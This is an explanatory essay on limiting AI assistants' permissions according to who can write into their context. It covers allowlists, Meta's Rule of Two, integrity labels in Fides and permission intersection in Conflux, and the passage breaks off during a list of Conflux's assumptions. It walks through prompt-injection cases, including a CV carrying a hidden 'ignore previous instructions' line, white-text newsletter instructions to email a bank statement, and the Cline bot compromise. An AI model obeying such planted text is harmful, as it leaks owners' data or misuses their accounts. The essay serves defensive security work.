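# Tying an AI assistant's permissions to who can write into its context

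## Who can put text in front of an assistant, and why that matters

An AI assistant is a language model joined to software that can take actions such as opening a web page, sending an email, moving an appointment or paying a bill. It works for one person, the owner, and uses that person's accounts. The model only produces text. That text can propose any action, and the surrounding software either carries it out or blocks it. A permission is an action that the software lets the assistant carry out. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses the word similarly, for the settings that determine when ChatGPT can read a connected account or act in it for the owner.

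Assistants of this kind came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's assistant, Muse, in its first six weeks, and the average purchase made through it exceeds $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI's rival, Dots, can also browse, send email and buy things. On December 2 it opened to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after previously costing $100 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

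An assistant that handles someone's email spends much of its time reading what other people wrote, and some of those people want it to do things its owner doesn't want. Should an assistant's permissions depend on who can put text in front of it, and on how much money or effort that takes?

### What the model reads

Before each output, the software hands the model a body of text, and the model works from that. This text is the context. OpenClaw's *Context*, a documentation page for an assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through chat apps, defines it as everything the software sends to the model for a run, and lists the parts:

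- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, the list of tools, the time, and the contents of some files that the software adds on every run
- the conversation so far
- tool calls and whatever came back from them, such as a web page, a file or the output of a command
- attachments and transcripts
- summaries of older conversation that no longer fits

Memory is stored on disk and becomes context only when the software reloads it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* has a similar list for workplace assistants that also includes connected apps and messages in a Slack channel.

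Suppose the owner types "what did I miss this morning?" The software puts the system prompt first and the question after it. The model proposes searching the inbox, the software runs the search, and the text of a dozen emails joins the context. One email has a link that looks relevant, so the model proposes opening it, and the text of a web page is added too. By the time the model writes its answer, the owner has written only six of the many thousands of words in the context. (In a sample printout in OpenClaw's documentation, the system prompt alone takes up about 9,600 tokens, the word fragments that models process.) The earliest chatbots had one user talking to one model, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), so the question of who else was writing hardly came up.

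The content of a message can also remain after the message itself is gone. If the assistant summarises a long conversation or saves a note to memory, a stranger's claim may reappear a week later in the assistant's own words, with nothing to show where it came from.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a related problem, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command in SQL, the language programs use to query a database. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets that text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models can't be fixed the same way. A model receives one run of tokens and predicts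 the next one, and that operation makes no distinction in kind between the owner's sentence and a sentence in an email.

Developers label outside text, and they can also train models to give some sources priority over others, which OpenAI researches under the name Instruction Hierarchy. But a label is also text in the context, so writers can imitate it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes an example. Some models use special strings to mark where a user or system turn begins, and on certain self-hosted setups a web page containing those strings could forge such a turn. OpenClaw therefore strips them from outside content before the model sees it, which blocks this one kind of forgery. David C thinks that labelling and training impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have it, and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) likewise calls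 it an unsolved weakness in all language models.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow its writer's instructions against the owner's wishes. In a mild example from David C, a recruiter's system tells a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements, and then includes the candidate's CV. One candidate hides text in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's reach the model as one piece of text, and if the model acts on the later one, the candidate gets the interview. Security people call this *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate only sent in a document and never touched the recruiter's system.

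The damage stays small because the system can only score CVs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the general point with two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If the recruiter's model had a payment account, the same hidden text would have a much more dangerous sink. David C prefers the older term "confused deputy", which means a program that one party tricks into misusing authority that another party gave it.

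OpenClaw's documentation cites a 2026 crowdsourced contest with 272,000 prompt-injection attacks across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The models probably went wrong more often than that, because an attack counted only if the assistant both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the newer model is better at resisting direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model himself, but still advises treating all external content as untrusted.

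The same OpenClaw page also cites success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once human attackers adapt to them. I.e., a low average rate gives limited comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If tries were independent and each had a 0.5% chance, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent. A defence that stops one message may stop all its near-copies, while an attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The calculation still shows why it matters how easily an attacker can send another message.

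Malicious messages can look ordinary. OpenAI's 2026 post reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like dull office correspondence about a restructuring, but includes a passing claim that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI comments that detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

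### The kinds of writer

A writer is the person or program that composed a piece of text in the context. Writers differ a good deal in how hard it is for them to get text into the context and in how well the owner can identify them. The rough ranking below runs from least to most trusted.

| Writer | What it costs to get text in | How well the owner knows who it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the web | Next to nothing: a comment, a review, an edit to an open page. The writer must then wait for an assistant to visit | Usually not at all |
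| A stranger with an email address or phone number | An account or a number, plus the owner's address. The text arrives without the assistant looking for it | An address or number, and little about the person behind it |
| A member of a shared group | An invitation, or one click if the group is open | A display name; whoever let the member in may know more |
| A contact | A prior relation with the owner, or control of the account of someone who has one | Well, while the account stays in the same hands |
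| A colleague | A job and the account that comes with it, or control of a colleague's account | Well: the employer knows the person and can close the account |
| The owner | Nothing for the owner; for anyone else, the owner's device or password | Best of all, through the login |

The entries at the top of the table differ in how much effort they take and how well the writer can choose a target. OpenAI notes that early injections could be as simple as an edit to a Wikipedia article, and OpenAI's 2025 post gives a hypothetical example in a comment on a holiday listing. Anyone can do this, but the writer can't easily choose whose assistant will read the text. An email takes slightly more effort and goes to one chosen person.

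Each new channel can add people who can write to an assistant. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots works inside Slack and Microsoft Teams and will eventually be available by text message. A workspace includes colleagues and often guests. A phone number that accepts the owner's texts may also receive texts from strangers, and what happens to those depends on how the software treats unknown numbers. Some writers will be programs. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a protocol that would let people's assistants deal with businesses' assistants. Where a shop's program belongs in the table will depend on what the protocol verifies about the shop.

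The right-hand column can also fail in ordinary ways. GitLab lists a flaw in OpenClaw's handling of Telegram, a messaging app. The allowlist, the list of senders whose messages the assistant accepts, could match on a username instead of the permanent numeric ID, so anyone who took over a contact's abandoned username could have passed for that contact.

The software can usually identify only a message's sender, the account or number that delivered it, and the sender may not have written all of the text. A friend who types a note and presses send is both sender and writer, but that friend may also forward an article, quote an earlier email or attach a PDF. The owner may likewise paste in someone else's text and ask what it means. OpenClaw's page on prompt injection says that even if only the owner can message the assistant, any web page, email or document it reads can carry hostile instructions.

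### Starting the assistant and being read by it

It is easy to confuse whose messages may start an assistant working with whose text it may read while it works. OpenClaw calls the first "trigger authorization" and the second "context visibility". By default, its allowlists govern only who can start the assistant.

A flaw from April 2026 shows that someone who can't start an assistant may still be able to put text in its context. In Slack, a person missing from OpenClaw's allowlist could post in a thread and get no response. If a person on the allowlist then replied in that thread, the assistant would legitimately start, and the thread would enter its context, including the unapproved message. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity as low, at 2.3. The route is still worth knowing because an outsider doesn't have to break into anything,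 only post a message and wait for an approved person to reply in the same thread.

Being able to start an assistant is a large power. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares the authority that the owner delegated to it. Someone whose text the assistant only reads would have less power if models never confused instructions with data. But models do confuse them, so that writer can sometimes get the assistant to do what a person with the right to start it could have asked for.

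The two are even harder to tell apart when an assistant acts unprompted. Forlini describes Dots as able to act proactively, and OpenAI's workspace agents can run on schedules and triggers. If the owner sets an assistant to run whenever an email arrives, any stranger who has the address can start it, whether or not the owner intended this.

### Four messages

Suppose an assistant has access to its owner's inbox, calendar, files and a payment account. People already use assistants much like this. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Muse and Dots can reach emails, logins and calendar events, and can make purchases. One morning the assistant receives four messages.

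A stranger writes from a free email account to ask for half an hour of the owner's time next week. The sender probably wrote the message. To answer usefully, the assistant must read the owner's calendar and send a reply that will reveal something about when the owner is free.

The owner's roofer, who is in their contacts, forwards an invoice for tiles and asks the owner to pay the supplier directly. The roofer sent the message, but the supplier wrote the invoice, and somebody else may have changed the account number along the way.

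The owner receives a newsletter they subscribed to years ago. Below the recipes, it contains instructions in white text on a white background for any AI assistant to find the latest bank statement and email it to an outside address. The publisher, an advertiser, or someone who got into the mailing system may have written them.

Then the owner texts: "Pay the roofer's invoice, and find a time for anyone who's asked to meet."

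Only the owner's text should obviously be able to start the assistant. But the assistant can't carry out the owner's order without reading the invoice and the stranger's request, and to find them it searches an inbox that also contains the newsletter. When it proposes the payment, its context may well include text from the owner, the roofer, a tile supplier, a stranger and whoever hid the paragraph under the recipes, and the software has to decide whether to allow the payment.

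There are five main views on how it should decide:

- Check the sender first. The owner settles in advance whose messages the assistant accepts, which is where OpenClaw's settings begin.
- Let the least trusted writer set the limit. Once a stranger's text is in the context, the assistant loses permissions that the owner would not give a stranger. Meta's Rule of Two is a relative of this view.
- Make writing costly. Someone unknown has to spend something, such as money or effort, before the assistant reads the message.
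- Attach permission to the request. The owner's order carries the right to do what it names, and nothing else in the context can add to that right.
- Leave the judgement to the model or the user. Developers train the model to resist manipulation, or the software asks the owner to confirm.

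## The case for checking who is speaking first

OpenClaw's developers put an assistant's defences in order, starting with identity, which means deciding who can talk to the assistant. Scope comes next, which covers where the assistant can act and which tools it has. The model comes last, because the developers assume that somebody will manage to manipulate it. They justify this order by saying that most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

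Suppose an unknown number texts the owner's assistant, "Hi, could you send me last month's bank statement?" The message has no hidden instructions and doesn't pretend to come from anyone else. The owner might send the same words, and a helpful model might comply. Training the model to spot manipulation does little here, since the only thing wrong with the request is who made it. The messaging app supplies the sender's number, so the software can check that first.

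The check runs in ordinary code before the model reads anything. If the software drops a stranger's messages, the model sees none of them, so neither persuasive wording nor 200 attempts will help the stranger on that channel. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* says that, on most channels, a stranger who writes privately "never reaches the model" under the default settings.

An owner can apply this kind of rule without security training. Most people can recognize their roofer's number, but few could tell whether a dull email about a restructuring is an attack. A list of approved senders is also easy to inspect. OpenClaw has an audit command that checks for ways strangers could start the assistant, and the first problem it recommends fixing is a chat that is open to anyone when the assistant has tools.

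OpenClaw gives no figures for its claim about most failures. Its security reports would also give a skewed count, because it normally closes reports of prompt injection unless the attacker also got past a login, a policy or a sandbox (a walled-off environment for running programs). The claim therefore rests on the developers' own experience. It's plausible, but it doesn't show how often the other kind of failure happens, where a trusted person starts the assistant and a stranger's text misleads it.

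### How OpenClaw decides whose messages to accept

OpenClaw works through the owner's messaging accounts. On WhatsApp, for example, it has no separate account for the assistant, so anyone with the owner's number can write to the account the assistant monitors. The owner can instead give the assistant its own number, which OpenClaw recommends for most setups.

For private messages, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* offers four policies, which the owner sets for each channel:

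- **Pairing** is the default on most channels. An unknown sender receives a code, and the software doesn't process the message unless the owner approves the sender.
- **Allowlist** blocks unknown senders without offering them a code.
- **Open** lets anyone write. The owner must also add a wildcard to the allowlist, which makes it harder to open the assistant to the public by accident.
- **Disabled** ignores all private messages.

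Suppose the roofer texts for the first time under the pairing policy. The software replies with an eight-character code and adds his request to a queue. The owner can phone him, check that the codes match, and approve him on a settings page or by typing a command. After that, his messages reach the model. If the owner does nothing for an hour, the code expires and the roofer has to write again. The owner can also dismiss the request, but OpenClaw's *Pairing* notes that this doesn't block the sender permanently.

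The queue holds three requests per channel account, and the software ignores further ones until a request expires or the owner approves one. This protects the owner from a flood of requests, but three strangers could keep the roofer out for an hour, or longer if they kept reapplying.

A few workplace channels skip pairing. OpenClaw's *Security* gives the example of ClickClack, where the software accepts every member of the workspace by default. Whoever invites people to that workspace therefore also decides who can command the assistant.

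Approval covers only private messages, and groups have their own checks. The software first checks the group policy, which by default admits only groups on a list. It then checks that list and any list of approved senders, and finally whether the message mentions the assistant. A message in an approved group that doesn't mention the assistant won't start it, but the software keeps the message as context for later. OpenClaw advises owners to choose a group's settings based on who is in it. A family chat can be open to all its members, while a room that strangers can join needs a list of approved senders or a rule that people must mention the assistant.

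The "command owner" ranks above ordinary approved senders and can update the software, restart it, change its configuration and approve commands. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that one tool stays reserved for this rank partly because it can read the configuration, which may expose secrets. If no command owner exists, approving someone by typed command automatically gives them the rank. An owner who approved the roofer that way before setting up their own account would make the roofer the command owner. Approving someone on the settings page gives them the rank only if the owner ticks a box.

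### Keeping approved senders apart

By default, private messages from every sender and channel go into one session. This works well when only the owner writes to the assistant, because they can start a conversation in WhatsApp and continue it in Telegram. But if other people can write to it too, a message from a roofer may be added to a context that already contains the owner's conversation with their sister.

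OpenClaw therefore recommends a setting that gives each sender on each channel a separate session. But by default, an assistant running outside a sandbox can still search and read the transcripts of other sessions. The sister's messages no longer enter the model's context automatically when the roofer writes, but the model can still look them up if he asks, unless the owner also restricts its access to transcripts.

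Another setting filters the text that arrives with a message, such as a quoted reply or the earlier posts in a thread. The default keeps all of it. A second option keeps only text from approved senders, and a third does the same but also keeps one explicitly quoted reply. If the roofer replies to a stranger's post in a group and asks the assistant about it, the second option removes the stranger's words and the third keeps them. OpenClaw warned in its May 2026 documentation that channels didn't yet apply this filter consistently.

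The filter limits who can write into the context as well as who can start the assistant. It works by sender, though, so it can remove a stranger's post from a thread but not a stranger's paragraph that an approved contact has pasted into a message.

### Everyone inside shares the same authority

Suppose the owner approves the roofer so that he can arrange a day for the work. The roofer now shares the authority the owner delegated to the assistant. Separate sessions help with privacy but, according to OpenClaw, don't change who shares that authority. If the assistant can pay bills, the roofer can ask it to pay one, and unless the owner has added further restrictions, it's up to the model to refuse.

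OpenClaw describes the same risk in a Slack workspace where everyone can message the assistant. Anyone there can get it to use its browser or files, or to run commands. They may also be able to extract any passwords or sensitive documents it holds. OpenClaw's default settings are meant for a single trusted operator, so commands run on the host computer without asking for confirmation.

OpenClaw says people who might attack each other need separate installations. Each installation should serve one person or a group whose members trust each other, with its own credentials and ideally its own computer or operating-system account. A team at one company can share an assistant if it is used only for business, runs on a dedicated machine, and isn't signed in to anybody's personal accounts. OpenClaw has named roles that limit what each teammate can do, but describes them as a way to organise work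 between people who already trust each other. It recommends that a business hosting several customers run one installation per customer, and has an experimental tool to set them up.

This is a sensible arrangement for households and teams. Neither person's assistant can reach the other's files, so the model doesn't have to keep track of who may see which file. It works less well for the roofer, who is neither a member of the household nor a stranger. He needs to know when the owner is free, but he doesn't need access to the bank account. The owner could set up a second assistant for tradespeople that sees only the calendar, but the owner would then be giving different senders different permissions, with a separate installation for each level of access.

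### Agents that answer only to people with write access

Coding agents have a similar problem on GitHub, where programmers store and develop software in shared projects called repositories. On a public repository, anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an issue, or comment on a proposed change, but only people with write access can change the code.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that its agent would respond only to comments that mention it by name and come from someone with write access. Other people can still comment for the humans on the project. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* confirms that the agent ignores comments from people without that access. GitHub also keeps those comments from reaching the agent, which blocks the route that worked in OpenClaw's Slack threads.

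Write access to code is a better basis for a yes-or-no decision than a place in someone's contacts. A person with write access can already change the code by hand, so letting them instruct an agent to change it adds little to their power. A roofer in the owner's contacts gains a great deal if he can instruct the owner's assistant, because he couldn't otherwise read the owner's email. The simple rule is reasonable when the agent's rights match the sender's, but not when the agent can reach secrets that the sender can't.

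GitHub doesn't rely on identity alone. According to Microsoft, the agent can push code only to branches (separate working copies of the project) whose names begin with "copilot/". Someone with write permission, other than the person who requested the work, must approve the agent's draft before GitHub runs the project's automated jobs on it.

Anthropic's GitHub Action, which runs the company's model Claude in developers' repositories, begins with the same rule. According to its *Security* file, only people with write access can start it, and other bots can't by default. A setting called `allowed_non_write_users` can lift the write-access requirement for named people or for everyone. The file calls this "a significant security risk" and says to use it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that labels incoming issues.

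### What happened when Cline opened the gate

Cline is an open-source coding tool with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a bot built on Anthropic's Action to read new bug reports and give a first response. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), they set the bot to accept issues from any GitHub user and let it run arbitrary shell commands on the machine where it worked.

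The bot could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with another automated process that published nightly versions of Cline and held the credentials to do so. Someone who could get the bot to run a command could tamper with that storage and eventually reach the credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. Khan (2026) recounts in *Clinejection* that he followed up several times without a substantive answer and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a site that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also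 installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

Cline took about eight hours to release a corrected version and revoke the token. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting the blog grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads. The damage could have been much worse, because the rest of the package matched the previous release, OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline says no malicious code was delivered.

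Nobody has shown for certain that the thief got in through the bot. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3 and considers the bot the most obvious way in, but calls the starting point unclear. The AI Incident Database likewise says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited it. Khan and Cline both confirm that the bot was open to everyone for about seven weeks and that a single bug report could have exposed the credentials.

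Khan also tested the weakness on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every attempt. That model had resisted attacks well in the contest that OpenClaw cites, though attacks there also had to stay hidden from the user. Its resistance in the contest did not protect a bot with this job and these tools. Khan's instruction asked the bot to install a package before continuing, which looks like a normal step for a program that helps with software.

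The default rule would have closed this route, because a person without write access couldn't have started the bot. That supports OpenClaw's order. But Cline's developers deliberately opened the bot to outsiders so that it could answer bug reports, which often come from people outside the project. It would have been of little use if it had ignored them.

Khan advised Cline to switch the bot off temporarily or remove its ability to run commands and edit files, leaving it able to read files and do a few necessary things on GitHub. Strangers could still have used the bot with those limits. Cline removed it and said it was working on a safer design for any replacement. The incident is good evidence against giving strong tools to a bot that anyone can use, but weaker evidence that the fix should be to restrict who can use it, since restricting either its users or its tools would have blocked the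 route through the bot.

### Admitting people or grading what they can do

GitHub's agent and the default form of Anthropic's Action make a single yes-or-no check on each sender. Anthropic's setting for people without write access can name individuals, but each person is still either allowed or not. OpenClaw's four policies for private messages work the same way. Allowing the stranger who wants a half-hour meeting next week would give them far too much access, but refusing them means the assistant can't help arrange the meeting.

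Some products instead give different people different permissions. OpenClaw has an optional setting that restricts the available tools according to who made the current request. In one example from its documentation, members of a Telegram group can't have the assistant run commands or read or write files, except for one member, identified by a numeric ID, who can have it run commands. The software takes the requester's identity from the messaging channel and never from the text, so a stranger can't get extra permissions by writing "this is the owner".

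Kindo, a vendor of AI agents for companies, bases tool permissions on employee groups. Kindo's *Tool Action Access Controls* explains that each company first decides which tools are available at all, and each group's settings can then grant or remove access. Someone who belongs to several groups gets the most permissive rule among them. A further setting determines whether a tool the person can use runs automatically, requires approval or is blocked. On a much smaller scale, pkg.go.dev's *policy* (2026) documents an open-source package that lets programmers reserve dangerous tools for administrators and limit how often each sender can use a tool.

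Grading takes more work to set up. An owner with 300 contacts and 20 tools would face 6,000 decisions, so they would need to sort contacts into a few groups, such as family, colleagues and tradespeople. Each group needs a sensible set of tools, and it isn't always obvious what a tool can be made to do. Cline's bot had no permission to publish anything, yet its shell access could have led to the credentials for publishing. A short list of trusted people is much easier to get right, which is an advantage for owners who won't spend much time on settings.

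A defender of OpenClaw's view can also reply that checking identity is only the first step. After deciding who can talk to the assistant, the owner is supposed to limit its tools and assume that the model may still fail. On this view, the yes-or-no gate removes most attackers with little effort, and finer rules deal with the people who remain. I think this answers the complaint that the gate is coarse, at least for assistants that don't need to serve strangers. An assistant that does, like Cline's bot, has to rely almost entirely on the second step.

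Grading by sender has another limit that more detailed settings wouldn't remove. OpenClaw sets which tools are available according to who made the current request, but according to its documentation, this doesn't authenticate the other content the model is reading. When the owner texts the order about the invoice and the meeting, the assistant gets all of the owner's tools and keeps them while it reads the stranger's email, the supplier's invoice and the hidden paragraph in the newsletter.

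## The case for letting the least trusted writer set the limit

The software could instead take some of the owner's tools away from the assistant when less trusted text arrives. The assistant can do anything the owner allows while its context holds only the owner's text, but once a stranger's email enters the context, it can do only what the owner would let it do at that stranger's request.

Because models can't reliably separate instructions from data, any text in the context may have shaped the next action the model proposes. The software can't determine which text did, so the cautious approach is to assume that all of it did and limit the assistant to what the least trusted writer is allowed to do. The software then doesn't need to recognise an attack, because the limit applies whether or not the model follows malicious instructions. It also applies when the owner started the assistant,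 if the context includes text from someone less trusted.

### The same rule for files and programs

Computer scientists had this idea long before language models. In 1977 Ken Biba of the research organisation MITRE was looking for ways to protect military computers from sabotage. He gave each program and file an integrity level, which expressed how far people could trust it. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

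program's new level = min(program's old level, file's level)

A program can change only files at or below its own level. If a program at the top-secret level reads a file at the secret level, it falls to secret and can no longer alter top-secret files. Biba proved that under these rules bad data can never reach a more trusted file, even through a chain of programs.

He also saw that under this rule, a program could read one wrong file and lock itself out of others that it needed to change until it was restarted. Biba proposed two other policies, and according to Young's university lecture notes, *Modeling Integrity*, only the one called strict integrity had much lasting influence. Strict integrity forbids a program to read anything less trusted than itself. That would suit an email assistant badly, because it couldn't open a stranger's message while it held the owner's powers.

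The low-water-mark rule returned in 2000 in LOMAC, Timothy Fraser's system for ordinary commercial computers. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe their rule for AI assistants as a descendant of Biba's and say that LOMAC ran into the same conflict between security and usefulness.

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) applied a similar idea to programs that combine code from several sources, such as a trusted library and something downloaded from a website. Java and Microsoft's .NET allowed such a program to do only what every function then in progress had the right to do. But this check left out any function that had already finished. Suppose A calls B, B finishes, and A then calls C. B may have changed the name of the file that C is about to delete, yet the check considers only A and C.

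Abadi and Fournet's alternative keeps a running set of current rights and updates it whenever a piece of code runs:

new current rights = old current rights ∩ rights of the code now running

The symbol ∩ means "whatever both sets contain". If B has no right to delete files, C runs without that right, regardless of what B did. As Banerjee and Naumann describe the effect, permissions after execution are at most those before it.

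An email in an assistant's context is like untrusted code that has already run. The assistant has finished reading the email by the time it proposes a payment, but the email may still have influenced the proposal. Abadi and Fournet also let trusted code explicitly restore its own rights after running something untrusted. An assistant's model can't have that power, since it may be following the email's instructions when it restores the rights. The owner or some ordinary code would have to restore them instead.

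If permissions can't be restored once they have been lowered, the limit is open to the old complaint that it is too restrictive. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann call history-based control safe, but warn that it may prevent authorised code from running.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a version of this that developers can apply as a checklist. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

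- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under this guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, code should combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

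Meta's example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email tells it to collect the private contents of the owner's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so a developer can stop it by removing any one of them:

- With only B and C, Email-Bot reads mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, and the spam never reaches the model.
- With only A and C, it can read anything and write to anyone, but has no real data. It might run in a test environment, for example.
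- With only A and B, it reads everything in the inbox, but can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The B and C version is the sender check again. The A and B version is closest to the low-water-mark rule, and is probably the most useful to an owner who wants help with a full inbox. An assistant can also switch versions during a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then cut off outside communication before it opens an internal system.

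When a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says the assistant should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check. The owner's order to pay the roofer and arrange the meetings is such a task, because it involves strangers' text, private accounts, and outgoing messages and payments.

The developer Simon Willison had earlier described a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together let an attacker steal data. Meta's rule builds on this and also covers attackers who want to change something. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He argued that an assistant that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. He added that making an exception for this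 pair would make the rule less simple.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An assistant without B can write to and communicate with any system except those that matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but it also makes B very broad. Suppose an assistant can send email from the owner's address but can't read the inbox. A malicious web page could get it to insult the owner's employer by email. On Ayzenberg's reading, the email account is itself a sensitive system, so this assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. But almost anything worth doing for an owner involves an account that matters, so for a personal assistant the rule comes close to requiring approval whenever untrusted text and consequential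 actions mix. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection is dependable.

### How Fides tracks integrity labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an experimental Microsoft system that enforces that separation in software. Fides gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records how far its source is trusted. In the simplest version the label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as sending an email to an outside address, ordinary code checks whether the proposal came from a trusted context and blocks the action if it didn't.

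A label can also list the people who may have written something. If A, B or C may have written one document, and B, C or D may have written another, then any of the four may have contributed to a summary of both. Fides also has secrecy labels, which list who may read the data. When the software combines two documents, only people who could read both may read the result.

With labels alone, this is as blunt as the low-water-mark rule, because the assistant loses every consequential tool after reading one email. Fides is therefore designed to keep untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of system,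 explains that this keeps the main model's context from becoming tainted, which leaves the model more freedom to act.

Sometimes the contents matter, of course. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to look through the three latest emails and put any requested meeting in the calendar. Fides can handle this in five steps:

1. The software fetches the emails and stores the untrusted text in variables.
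2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The main model reads that answer.
4. If it is "yes", the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model passes this variable to the calendar tool.

The stranger's email has influenced the main model through a single yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues think an answer that short is unlikely to carry an attack, so an owner's policy can allow the calendar entry. This is a small, deliberate exception to the rule that untrusted text removes permissions.

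The main model is now fairly safe, but the contents of the variables aren't. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could persuade the second model to return an empty summary. The risk is greater with the roofer's invoice, because the main model could pass a variable with a fraudulent account number straight to the payment tool. Fides can guard against this by requiring certain details to come from a trusted source. In one example, the recipient of a message must be trusted, though its body may come from the web. If the owner applied the same rule to payments, the assistant could pay the invoice only if it already had the roofer's account number from a source the owner trusts.

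Two labels also let the owner make few distinctions between people. Costa and colleagues' tests treated the body of every email as untrusted, whoever had sent it, to get a clear baseline. A friend's note and a scam then have the same effect on what the assistant may do. Labels that list possible writers contain enough information to tell them apart, but the software still needs a rule for turning a list of names into permissions.

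### Conflux and permission intersection

Conflux, a system from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt at the University of Oxford, records everyone whose text influenced a proposed action and looks up what each of them may do. The action can go ahead only if all of those writers would be allowed to take it. This rule is called permission intersection.

They write P(u, a) to mean that writer u may take action a. For a group of writers X, the permitted actions are:

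Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) holds for every u in X}

If X is empty or contains an unknown writer, the software refuses. An action is a *privilege escalation* if any writer who influenced it lacks permission for it when it runs.

The main example is set in an office. Ava asks an assistant to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava chose the tool and the customer, but the new status comes from Ben's text, so both of them influenced the update. The software makes the update only if both of them are allowed to edit customer records.

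This is more flexible than calling Ben's report trusted or untrusted. If Ben were allowed to edit customer records but not to issue refunds, his report would block a refund but not the update. The refusal can be annoying, though, because Ava could have read the report and typed in the status herself. A defender would answer that Ava would probably notice a strange instruction in the report, whereas the software can't rely on the model to detect one. Without the rule, Ben could edit records through Ava's assistant.

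Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation differently, as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. Suppose a colleague who may make payments hides an instruction to pay a friend. Ji and colleagues would count the payment as an escalation because the user never asked for it, but Conflux wouldn't, because everyone who influenced the payment had permission to make it. Their definition is closer to what an owner cares about, but they acknowledge that the minimum set of actions often isn't known in advance. Conflux needs only a record of writers and a table of permissions.

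Under Conflux's rule, reading more can never add a permission. If every member of a large group may take an action, then every member of a smaller group within it may take it too. In symbols:

if X ⊆ Y, then Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X)

Mathematicians call this property monotonicity, and it explains why the order in which an assistant reads things can matter. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that the rule is no stricter than it has to be, because any rule that used the same names and table but allowed more would permit something that one of the writers is not allowed to do.

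The paper's central theorem says that no privilege escalation will occur if five assumptions hold:

- Every action goes through the check, and none reaches the outside world by another route.
- The record of writers is accurate. It names the source of every input that influenced the proposal, even one that only affected the choice of tool or recipient, and copying text into a new document doesn't remove its original writer from the record.
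- The software really does apply the intersection rule.
- The action that runs is the one that passed the check, under the permissions in force at that moment.
- The list of writers has at least one name on it and no unknown ones.

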